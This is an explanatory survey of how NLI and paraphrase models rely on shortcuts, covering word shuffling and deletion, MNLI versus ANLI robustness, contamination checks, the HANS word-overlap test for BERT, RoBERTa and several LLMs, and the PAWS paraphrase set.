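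Shuffling the words of a sentence often leaves a model's answer unchanged. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the words of one sentence in each example of six GLUE tasks with two labels. On five of the tasks, the models kept 75% to 90% of their correct answers. On the sixth, CoLA, accuracy fell to about chance.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled each MNLI pair 100 ways and found that RoBERTa labelled at least one version correctly for 98.7% of pairs. A model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries, so a second result is more useful. For pairs it had labelled correctly when intact, RoBERTa also labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly. A model that ignored word order would score 100% on this measure, so RoBERTa was using order to some extent.

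Sinha and colleagues also gave 200 shuffled pairs to two NLI experts, who labelled 58% and 38% of them correctly. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the comparison exaggerates the model's advantage.

Standard training also gives a model no way to reject nonsense. When Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label and trained RoBERTa on damaged examples, it correctly labelled 97% of damaged MNLI inputs as invalid, while its accuracy on intact pairs fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. Confident answers to nonsense therefore come partly from the choice of labels and training examples, and don't prove that the model is unable to distinguish nonsense from real sentences.

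### Measuring what is left

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) repeated the experiments with eight LLMs alongside fine-tuned encoders. Four of the LLMs are open-weight models: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3. The other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, ran on a cloud service. The prompt gave the two sentences and asked for a one-word answer. Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering. Each task had only one prompt template, so the absolute scores might differ with another wording.

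To compare systems and tasks, they calculate the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c).

Here s_clean is the score on intact items, s_pert the score on damaged ones and c the score expected by chance. R is 100 if the damage leaves the score unchanged and 0 if it lowers the score to chance. RoBERTa, for example, scores 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs, where chance is 33.3%, and has an R of 72 when the nouns are removed. It keeps 72% of the 54.5 points it had above chance, so its accuracy without nouns is 33.3 + 0.72 × 54.5, or about 73%.

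The raw loss is about 15 points. RoBERTa loses slightly more on RTE, a small entailment dataset with two labels, where its accuracy falls 17 points, from 70.8% to 54.0%. But chance on RTE is 50%, so R is only 100 × 4.0 / 20.8, or 19, which shows that similar losses in accuracy can leave very different amounts of performance above chance.

Damaged text can also push an LLM towards one answer. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 96% of MNLI pairs, compared with 63% when the pairs were intact. Its accuracy would fall even if its scores still contained information about which pairs were entailments. To separate these two effects, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recentre the scores. For item i and answer y, the centred score is

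s_i(y) − (1/N) Σ_j s_j(y),

the model's score for that answer minus its average score for the same answer over all N items. The prediction is the answer with the highest centred score. Suppose "neutral" averages 0.7 and "entailment" 0.2, and that on one pair they score 0.5 and 0.4. The raw prediction is "neutral", but "neutral" is 0.2 below its average and "entailment" is 0.2 above, so the centred prediction is "entailment".

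Centring the answers raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI without nouns from 22 to 49. Centring doesn't use the correct labels, but it treats a strong overall preference for one answer as a bias, which is reasonable when the labels are about equally common.

An older correction, from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), estimates the preference by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A". *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that when a task compares two texts and both are "N/A", the model may lean towards entailment because they match. Averaging over real items avoids this problem.

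### MNLI and ANLI

The main comparison is between MNLI and ANLI, an NLI dataset built in three rounds by writers who tried to fool a strong model. The table gives R after noun removal. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used raw answers for RoBERTa, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, and centred scores for the rest.

| System | Clean accuracy, MNLI | R without nouns, MNLI | Clean accuracy, ANLI | R without nouns, ANLI |
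|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

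Every system that answers directly keeps more accuracy on MNLI (36–72%) than on ANLI (14–29%). Size matters little, since the two OLMo 3 models differ by only two points on MNLI. After shuffling, the four open-weight models also keep more accuracy on MNLI (32–52%) than on ANLI (2–18%).

Grok 4.7 is the exception, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Reasoning might explain the difference, but this is one model tested on 400 items per task, and it was scored on raw answers because it returned no answer scores to recentre. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would also have shown little robustness on MNLI if scored that way. Mistral Large 3, which was scored on raw answers too, does not keep at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, although Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every system except Grok 4.7 does.

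The contrast between MNLI and ANLI also depends on which words are removed. Without verbs, GPT-4o keeps 71% on MNLI and 64% on ANLI, and Mistral Large 3 keeps 50% and 47%. Without numerals, the open-weight models lose almost none of their above-chance performance on MNLI but about 30% of it on ANLI, where more of the answers presumably depend on dates and quantities.

Part of the gap may come from text length. Removing nouns takes about 24 words from a premise in ANLI's first round and about six from an MNLI premise, by Talman and colleagues' counts. The MNLI–ANLI comparison alone therefore can't show that cues in the hypothesis cause the gap.

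Word order can affect an LLM's internal representations even when the model keeps most of its accuracy on shuffled text. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal representations of pairs of models. Their similarity was 0.47 when both models read the same sentence, 0.44 when one read a paraphrase and 0.22 when one read the words in scrambled order.

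But for some tasks, the words may be enough even without their order. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract answers to competition mathematics problems from written-out reasoning. The models still scored 62–90% after the researchers shuffled the words of the reasoning, but at most 3% after the researchers replaced them with random words.

### Memorisation or shortcuts

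MNLI has been online for years, so an LLM may have seen its test items in pretraining and may recognise them even with words missing. If this explains the robustness, removing words should reduce accuracy less on items from the pretraining data than on other items, and least on the benchmarks with the most leaked text. Alternatively, the model may be using cues in the hypothesis that remain after words are removed. In that case, accuracy should fall less on items that can be solved from the hypothesis alone, whether or not the model has seen them, and this advantage should disappear when the words that carry the cues are removed.

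Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first looked for signs that models had already seen the test items. They hid a word from each item and had Qwen3.8-27B guess it. The model was right 43–70% of the time on tasks with two texts, but it could often copy the word from the other text. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model was right 29% of the time on MNLI and 27–34% on the ANLI rounds, so MNLI did not stand out. A second measure, based on the probabilities a model assigns to an item's least likely words, was highest for ANLI's first two rounds in OLMo 3 32B.

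OLMo's developers publish its pretraining data, so the researchers could also search it for the benchmark text. They found 21% of MNLI premises and over 70% of those in ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia. If exposure to the text made a model robust, the model should have been more robust on ANLI than on MNLI.

They then compared the items whose premises they had found to the remaining items, for four models, four datasets and five kinds of damage. Only seven of the 80 differences were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and the seven went in both directions.

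This is good evidence that having seen the premise does not help, but weaker evidence about having seen the whole labelled item. Only 10 to 18 items per task had a hypothesis that turned up in the data, too few for a comparison, and the search would have missed reworded or reformatted copies. The search also used the data for OLMo 2, because the index for OLMo 3 was not yet available.

To test for shortcuts, the researchers used Gururangan and colleagues' division of items into easy and hard for a hypothesis-only classifier. When they removed nouns, accuracy on easy MNLI items fell 7.5 points less than on hard ones for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 less for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 less for Qwen3.8-27B. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", accuracy fell 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items than on the hard ones, as the shortcut account predicts.

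The same account fits the other models less well. Muse Glimmer 30B showed the effect only when verbs were missing or the words were shuffled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed it only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 did not show it. When nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, the opposite of the prediction. The hosted models' training data are not public, so these models may have memorised MNLI. They may also use cues that this simple classifier cannot detect.

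### Items no model has seen

New test items rule out memorisation directly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 as premises and dropped any that shared a 13-word sequence with OLMo's pretraining data. Two LLMs that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for each premise both in a style that followed MNLI's instructions and examples and in a "cue-free" style, for which the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

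Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only pairs for which every label matched it. This left 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-free pairs. Another 52 pairs, taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles, bring the total to 368.

The two styles did differ in their cues. A classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right and 41.9% of the cue-free ones. It scored 54.3% on MNLI itself, so the MNLI-style items have stronger cues than MNLI does.

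| Model | R without nouns, MNLI style | R without nouns, cue-free | R with only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | R with only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
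| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When nouns are removed, all eight LLMs keep more accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs are left, all seven models tested keep more on the cue-free items. Memorisation cannot explain either result. Both fit the explanation that MNLI-style hypotheses carry much of their information in words such as "not", while cue-free hypotheses carry more of it in nouns and verbs.

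The reversal alone does not prove that the models use a shortcut, because a model that correctly combined "not" with the premise would also lose accuracy when "not" was removed. Comparing easy and hard items gives stronger evidence. When nouns were removed from the MNLI-style items, accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones, and the difference was statistically reliable for seven of the eight models. Those seven include the hosted models that had shown no such effect on MNLI. The effect may have appeared here because the cues in the new items are stronger.

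The new set is small, most items were labeled by only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy differs between the two styles by about four points, or roughly six items in 150. The agreement among eight models makes chance a less likely explanation, but the models all answered the same items, so they are not independent tests. Cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which could affect how much information remains after a deletion.

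The eight LLMs score 93–98% on intact cue-free items. The known hypothesis cues can't explain these scores, since the classifier that relies on them gets only 41.9%. So a model that uses cues when they are available may still be able to draw the inference without them. The robustness results show that a model can score high on MNLI without understanding both sentences, but they do not show that high-scoring models lack that ability. However, the cue-free items are easier than MNLI, and they may still contain cues that depend on both texts, such as word overlap, because the instructions targeted cues in the hypothesis.

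### When the model already knows the answer

Accuracy can also survive without cues or leaked test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. They damaged the evidence and left the questions intact. A classifier that saw only the questions scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly below the majority baseline of 64.9%, so the wording of the questions was of little use in predicting the answers.

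As the evidence got worse, most models answered "yes" more often. The researchers therefore measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no (0.5 is chance). The five models compared on both datasets kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC on BioASQ without evidence, and 26–51% on MNLI without premises. With only the nouns and verbs of the evidence, they kept 83–96% on BioASQ. On MNLI, with only the nouns and verbs of both sentences, they kept 38–47%.

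The most likely reason is that the models learned a good deal of biomedicine from other texts. A model that has learned whether a drug treats a disease can answer a question about it without the passage. On BioASQ questions that ask for a name or fact, models kept about as much performance without evidence on questions newer than their training data as on older ones. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that some of the questions were in their training data. There were too few recent yes-or-no questions to repeat the check on them.

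## The HANS test of word overlap in natural language inference

A model may keep its accuracy on damaged text because it uses a shortcut, can guess the missing words, or learned the answer in training. A controlled test set narrows these possibilities by using complete sentences for which a specific shortcut gives the wrong answer. The best-known such test set for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues built to test whether models answer "entailment" simply because the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise.

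### Three rules that usually work

McCoy and colleagues describe three heuristics, or rules, that a model might learn. The lexical overlap heuristic is to assume that a premise entails every hypothesis made up only of words from the premise. The subsequence heuristic is to assume that it entails every unbroken run of its own words. The constituent heuristic is to assume that it entails every complete subtree of its parse tree, the diagram that shows how words group into phrases and clauses.

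The rules are nested, because a constituent is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run always consists of words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore also make every mistake that the narrower rules lead to. The reverse does not hold. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" form an unbroken run but not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the senator is the one who danced.

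| Heuristic | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | "The artist and the student called the judge" entails "The student called the judge" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced" |
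| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" |

A model trained on MNLI may learn these rules because MNLI contains far more pairs that fit them than pairs that break them. Some models are also more prone to one rule than another because of how they represent a sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested four models trained on MNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes words in sequence; SPINN, which uses a parse tree; and BERT.

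### Building the pairs

Each pair comes from a template, a sentence pattern with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. One template for the subsequence heuristic is

The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V,

where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates for entailed pairs and five for non-entailed ones, which makes 30 in all. With 1,000 pairs from each template, HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed.

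The researchers kept the examples for each heuristic separate. In the lexical overlap pairs, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise, and in the subsequence pairs it is never a constituent of the premise. A model's score on either part therefore measures its performance only on cases that the narrower heuristics do not cover.

The researchers also tried to rule out easier ways of getting the answer. If "The student read the book" were paired with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because books don't read. The nouns in the core vocabulary are therefore plausible subjects for all the verbs and plausible objects for all the transitive ones. Some templates needed extra words, which they checked by hand.

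The HANS templates also use verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction where the templates use them.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear for its sentences. For example, given the premise "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since both may have helped each other, or a contradiction, since someone who hears only the premise will probably assume that the actor did not help the judge. The researchers took each model's most probable label of the usual three and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the probabilities of those two labels instead, or merging the labels before training, made little difference.

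### Scores by label

The table shows accuracy on MNLI and on the six parts of HANS. Guessing at random between the two HANS labels would give 50% accuracy on each part.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
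| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models were nearly perfect on entailed pairs, but nine of their twelve scores on non-entailed pairs were below 10%. Chance accuracy on the non-entailed pairs is arguably higher than 50%. A model that picked at random among its three original labels would get 67% of them right, because two of the three labels count as correct.

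The overall score barely reflects this pattern. Half the pairs are entailed, so the score is the mean of the accuracy on entailed pairs, a_E, and the accuracy on non-entailed pairs, a_N. A program that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall, with a_E = 100 and a_N = 0, and so does a program that flips a coin, with 50 on each label. The four models in the table give highly consistent answers that are consistently wrong on one label, but their overall scores of 50% to 55% would on their own suggest guessing.

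A better summary is

J = a_E + a_N − 100,

which statisticians call Youden's index. It equals the percentage of entailed pairs that a model labels "entailment" minus the percentage of non-entailed pairs that it gives the same label. A perfect model has a J of 100, and a model whose answers have nothing to do with the right label has a J of 0, whatever its favourite answer. BERT averages 97% on entailed pairs and 12% on the others, so its J is only 9. For the other three models it is about 1.

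BERT's few successes are unevenly spread. It got 39% of the non-entailed conjunctions right, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists". But it also wrongly rejected 23% of the entailed conjunctions, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" paired with "The secretaries saw the actors". J for the conjunctions is 16 (39 minus 23), so much of the 39% reflects a greater tendency to reject conjunctions whether or not they are entailed. BERT got 0% on subject–object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" paired with "The artist mentioned the senators", and 0% on non-entailed passives.

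BERT did better with clauses that begin with words such as "if" and "unless". About half the time, it correctly labelled "The senators ran" as not entailed by "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor". It always correctly labelled "The banker ran" as entailed by "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", so it had learned something about the difference between words like "unless" and "because". But it scored 0% when the hypothesis was the main clause, as in "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" with "The doctors resigned".

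BERT scored lower on subsequence sentences (4%) than on constituent sentences (16%), although the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that their subsequence sentences may be harder than the constituent ones, or that BERT follows the subsequence heuristic but makes exceptions for some constituents.

### Whether the items are just hard

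Some HANS sentences are difficult even for people. Many readers of "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" first take "the doctors" as the object of "presented" and then have to start again. Psychologists have found that people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" sometimes say afterwards that Jerry played the violin.

McCoy and colleagues tested Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and three linguists who had not heard of the project to see whether difficulty could explain the models' low scores. The workers averaged 76% on HANS and the linguists 97%. Mechanical Turk workers had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people than MNLI.

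But the crowd workers got 75% of the entailed pairs right and 77% of the others, for a J of 52, compared with BERT's 9. Difficulty should lower accuracy on both labels, as it did for these workers, so it doesn't explain why BERT got 97% of the entailed pairs right and 12% of the others.

The researchers discarded the answers of 105 workers who got any of ten control questions wrong and kept those of the other 95, so 76% is the score of relatively careful workers. This selection probably did not remove people who only matched words, so it is unlikely to explain the balance between labels. Five of the controls paired a sentence with itself, and five paired a sentence with its negation, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" with "The doctor did not see the lawyer". Someone who only matched words would pass both kinds, because "did" and "not" do not occur in the premise. The controls would have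 caught people who answered "entailment" to everything.

The models can learn to solve these pairs, since BERT got nearly all of them right after the researchers added similar sentences to its training data.

### What template sentences cannot show

The 1,000 pairs from one template differ mostly in their nouns and verbs, so they amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent tests. BERT's 0% accuracy on subject–object swaps is one finding about one construction. The relevant sample size for judging how widely a model relies on word matching is closer to 30 than to 30,000.

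The HANS sentences are also odd. "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" is grammatical, but most people would write "next to", and "by the actor" looks like part of a passive. A model might treat such a sentence differently from ordinary text. HANS doesn't measure how often ordinary text contains pairs where word matching fails, so a score of 12% on its non-entailed half doesn't show how often a model would be wrong in actual use.

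Every HANS hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise, so the test also lacks a comparison with hypotheses that use other words. A model that answered "entailment" to any pair of short sentences about lawyers and actors would get the same scores as one that matched words, so researchers could not distinguish the two using HANS alone.

McCoy and colleagues partly address these concerns with an older set of artificial comparisons, which differ from HANS in construction and vocabulary. In simplified form, one pair is "The cat is not more nasty than the dog" and "The dog is not more nasty than the cat". BERT trained on MNLI got 100% of the entailed pairs right, but only 28% of the short non-entailed pairs and 26% of the long ones. The failure therefore extends beyond the HANS templates, although these comparisons are also artificial.

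### Natural sentences and the reverse bias

In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on all of SNLI, whose sentences were written by people. They divided the pairs into seven groups by the hypothesis's word overlap with the premise and, as in HANS, merged the neutral and contradiction labels. The table gives accuracy averaged over three training runs.

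| Word overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0 to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
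| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

With full word overlap, BERT's results closely resemble its results on HANS. It gets almost every entailed pair right and 13.3% of the non-entailed pairs. These sentences did not come from templates, so the HANS scores are unlikely to be due only to strange sentences.

Labelling errors could explain part of the low 13.3% score, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. As noted earlier, 8.8% of entailed SNLI hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, or roughly 17,000 entailed pairs and 800 non-entailed ones. If just 2% of those entailed pairs were mislabelled as non-entailed, they would make up over a third of the non-entailed group, and a model that understood them would be marked wrong on each. But even if half the group were mislabelled, a model that understood every pair would score about 50%. HANS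 avoids this problem because each label follows from the template.

The bias towards entailment disappears almost completely once the hypothesis contains a single new word. In the group with at least 80% but not full overlap, BERT gets 83.0% of the non-entailed pairs right. In one example, the premise describes two men in wheelchairs and the hypothesis describes two women in wheelchairs. A model can get this right by comparing "women" with "men", without working out the structure of either sentence, but a full-overlap pair has no new word to compare. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that HANS covers only a small part of the range over which overlap could matter.

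They also found a tendency to answer "non-entailment" when the sentences share few words, which they call the reverse bias. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", though the two sentences share no words. On entailed pairs with some overlap but less than 20%, BERT's accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 96.7% on non-entailed pairs. HANS cannot detect this bias because it has no pairs with low overlap, so a model could score 100% on HANS and still have it.

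The evidence that low overlap acts as a shortcut is weaker than the evidence for full overlap. Entailed pairs with few shared words require knowledge of word meanings, for instance that "youthful human beings" are young people, so they may be harder even for a model that doesn't use overlap as a cue. When neither answer is clearly favoured, a model may also default to "non-entailment" because that answer covers two of the three original labels. The failure is also milder, as BERT distinguishes entailment from non-entailment much better when overlap is under 20% (J = 52) than when it is full (J = 13).

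### New runs of BERT and RoBERTa

HANS scores from a single training run can be misleading. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI three times each, with standard training, and tested them on HANS. The table gives the average accuracy ± standard deviation across the runs.

| Model | Overall | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
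| BERT | 52.4% ± 1.7 | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 1.4% ± 1.2 | 5.3% ± 0.9 |
| RoBERTa | 74.5% ± 1.4 | 80.5% ± 5.5 | 30.2% ± 6.7 | 40.7% ± 4.4 |

BERT's result is about the same as in 2019. The standard deviation of its scores on the non-entailed overlap pairs is as large as their average, so one run could suggest that BERT never gets these pairs right and another that it sometimes does.

RoBERTa does much better, but its overall score of 74.5% also averages very different results. It gets most of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, including swaps such as the doctors and the lawyer, so it is usually sensitive to who did what to whom when the words change order. But it still wrongly accepts about 70% of the non-entailed subsequences, where the hypothesis is a piece of the premise in its original order.

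Results also differ between research groups. Rajaee and colleagues report 29.3% accuracy for BERT on all non-entailed HANS pairs, while the original paper reports 12% and the 2026 runs average about 5%. Differences in training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, may explain some of the gap. The two later studies agree more closely on RoBERTa, at 48.2% and about 50%. The instability would not have shown up on ordinary test data. Across Rajaee and colleagues' three BERT runs, the standard deviation was 0.3 points on MNLI and 4.6 on the non-entailed HANS pairs.

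### Large language models

An LLM that has not been fine-tuned on MNLI may not have learned its regularities. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight LLMs on 3,000 HANS pairs per heuristic, balanced across labels and templates, and later added two Llama 3 models. The prompts offered the three usual labels. The table gives accuracy on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs, for a prompt with no worked examples.

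| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 | 85.6% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3 / 96.8 | 99.7 / 39.9 | 83.9 / 11.1 | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.3 / 89.2 | 88.3 / 48.3 | 79.0 / 40.1 | 62.2% |
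| Llama 2 70B | 66.9 / 40.7 | 61.6 / 53.8 | 77.8 / 34.9 | 57.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.0 / 42.2 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 95.9 / 0.8 | 54.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.9 / 40.0 | 72.8 / 46.4 | 60.6 / 25.4 | 42.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 | 49.4% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 75.4 / 41.7 | 82.4 / 25.5 | 79.4 / 14.6 | 40.0% |

GPT-4 got nearly all the overlap pairs right but still wrongly accepted about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequences and a fifth of the non-entailed constituents. Like RoBERTa, most of the stronger models did much better when the hypothesis reordered the premise's words than when it repeated a piece of the premise. Gemini-Pro's written reasoning suggests how these errors can happen. For the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers", the reasoning described the sentences as "syntactically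 identical", and the model answered "entailment".

The weaker LLMs' low scores on non-entailed pairs are harder to interpret. Llama 2 13B and ChatGLM3-6B also favoured "entailment" on the balanced MNLI items, so at least part of their failure on HANS comes from a general bias towards that answer. Mistral-7B had the opposite bias, which raised its score on the non-entailed pairs.

Yuan and colleagues also added three worked examples from MNLI to the prompt, which made several models much more likely to answer "entailment". GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, and ChatGLM3-6B answered "entailment" to every HANS pair. When the examples came from the shortcut test sets instead, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 90.3% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right. The researchers describe the results with these examples as still worse than with none, but on the HANS pairs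 J rose for all three heuristics, from 53 to 77 for overlap, from 17 to 38 for subsequences and from 8 to 17 for constituents.

They also conclude that prompting a model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting) notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Their example is Llama 2 13B, whose accuracy on non-entailed constituents rose from 0.8% to 41.7%. But its accuracy on entailed constituents fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, and J went from −3 to −4, so the model had become no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart and was only answering "entailment" less often. GPT-4's results on HANS were mixed, with J rising from 77 to 90 on constituents but falling from 69 to 59 on subsequences.

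The paper also reports that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they answer without reasoning. This holds for Llama 2 when the prompt includes MNLI examples. Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs drops from 75.3% for the 7B model to 48.5% for the 13B model and 3.6% for the 70B model. Without examples, the 7B and 70B models score within one percentage point of each other on these pairs, and the 70B model does better on non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs. The Llama 3 results fit the claim for subsequence and constituent pairs but not for overlap pairs.

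All these LLMs are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current systems would perform. A brief search found no results on HANS, or on a close equivalent for NLI, for the strongest models of 2025 and 2026. A high score from one of them would need careful checking, because the HANS pairs and the code that generates them have been public since 2019 and may be in the training data. A better test would use new constructions in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow from it.

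## Controlled tests in paraphrase, fact checking and argument tasks

HANS tests one cue in one task, but between 2018 and 2020 researchers also built controlled tests for other cues in NLI and for paraphrase detection, fact checking and argument reasoning. Models that did well on ordinary test data usually did much worse on these. Some of the tests also require knowledge that the training data lack, so a low score on those is weaker evidence that a model relies on a shortcut.

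### Paraphrases made of the same words

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, labeled for whether they mean the same thing. In about 1,000 of these pairs, both questions consist of exactly the same words, and 80% of those pairs are paraphrases. Training on QQP therefore gives a model at most about 200 examples in which a different word order changes the meaning.

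To get more such examples, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, wrote a program that swaps words of the same kind within a sentence, such as two adjectives or two place names. It keeps the new sentence if a language model rates it about as natural as the old one. For example, it turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Annotators corrected or rejected clumsy sentences. Five people then judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

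Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so only 31.3% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases. For a second set, from Wikipedia, the researchers also used back-translation, in which one program translates a sentence into German and another translates it back. This tends to keep the meaning but change the word order or a few words, and 44.2% of the Wikipedia pairs are paraphrases.

The table gives accuracy on QQP and on the Quora part of PAWS. The bag-of-words model compares the words and adjacent word pairs in the two sentences, and DIIN is a neural network that compares the sentences word by word.

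| Model | QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| DA | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

A program that labeled every pair a paraphrase would score about 31% on PAWS, so BERT's 33.5% is what we would expect if it treated shared words as proof of shared meaning. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because BERT also ranked the pairs poorly. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on the ranking, was 35.1%, compared with about 31% for a random ranking. The annotators' individual votes matched the majority for 92.0% of the Quora pairs, even before the researchers removed the pairs with low agreement.

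With about 12,000 PAWS pairs added to its training data, BERT reached 85.0% on PAWS and still scored 90.5% on QQP. It was therefore able to use word order, but training on QQP alone had rarely required it. The gains for ESIM and DA are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69% on PAWS.

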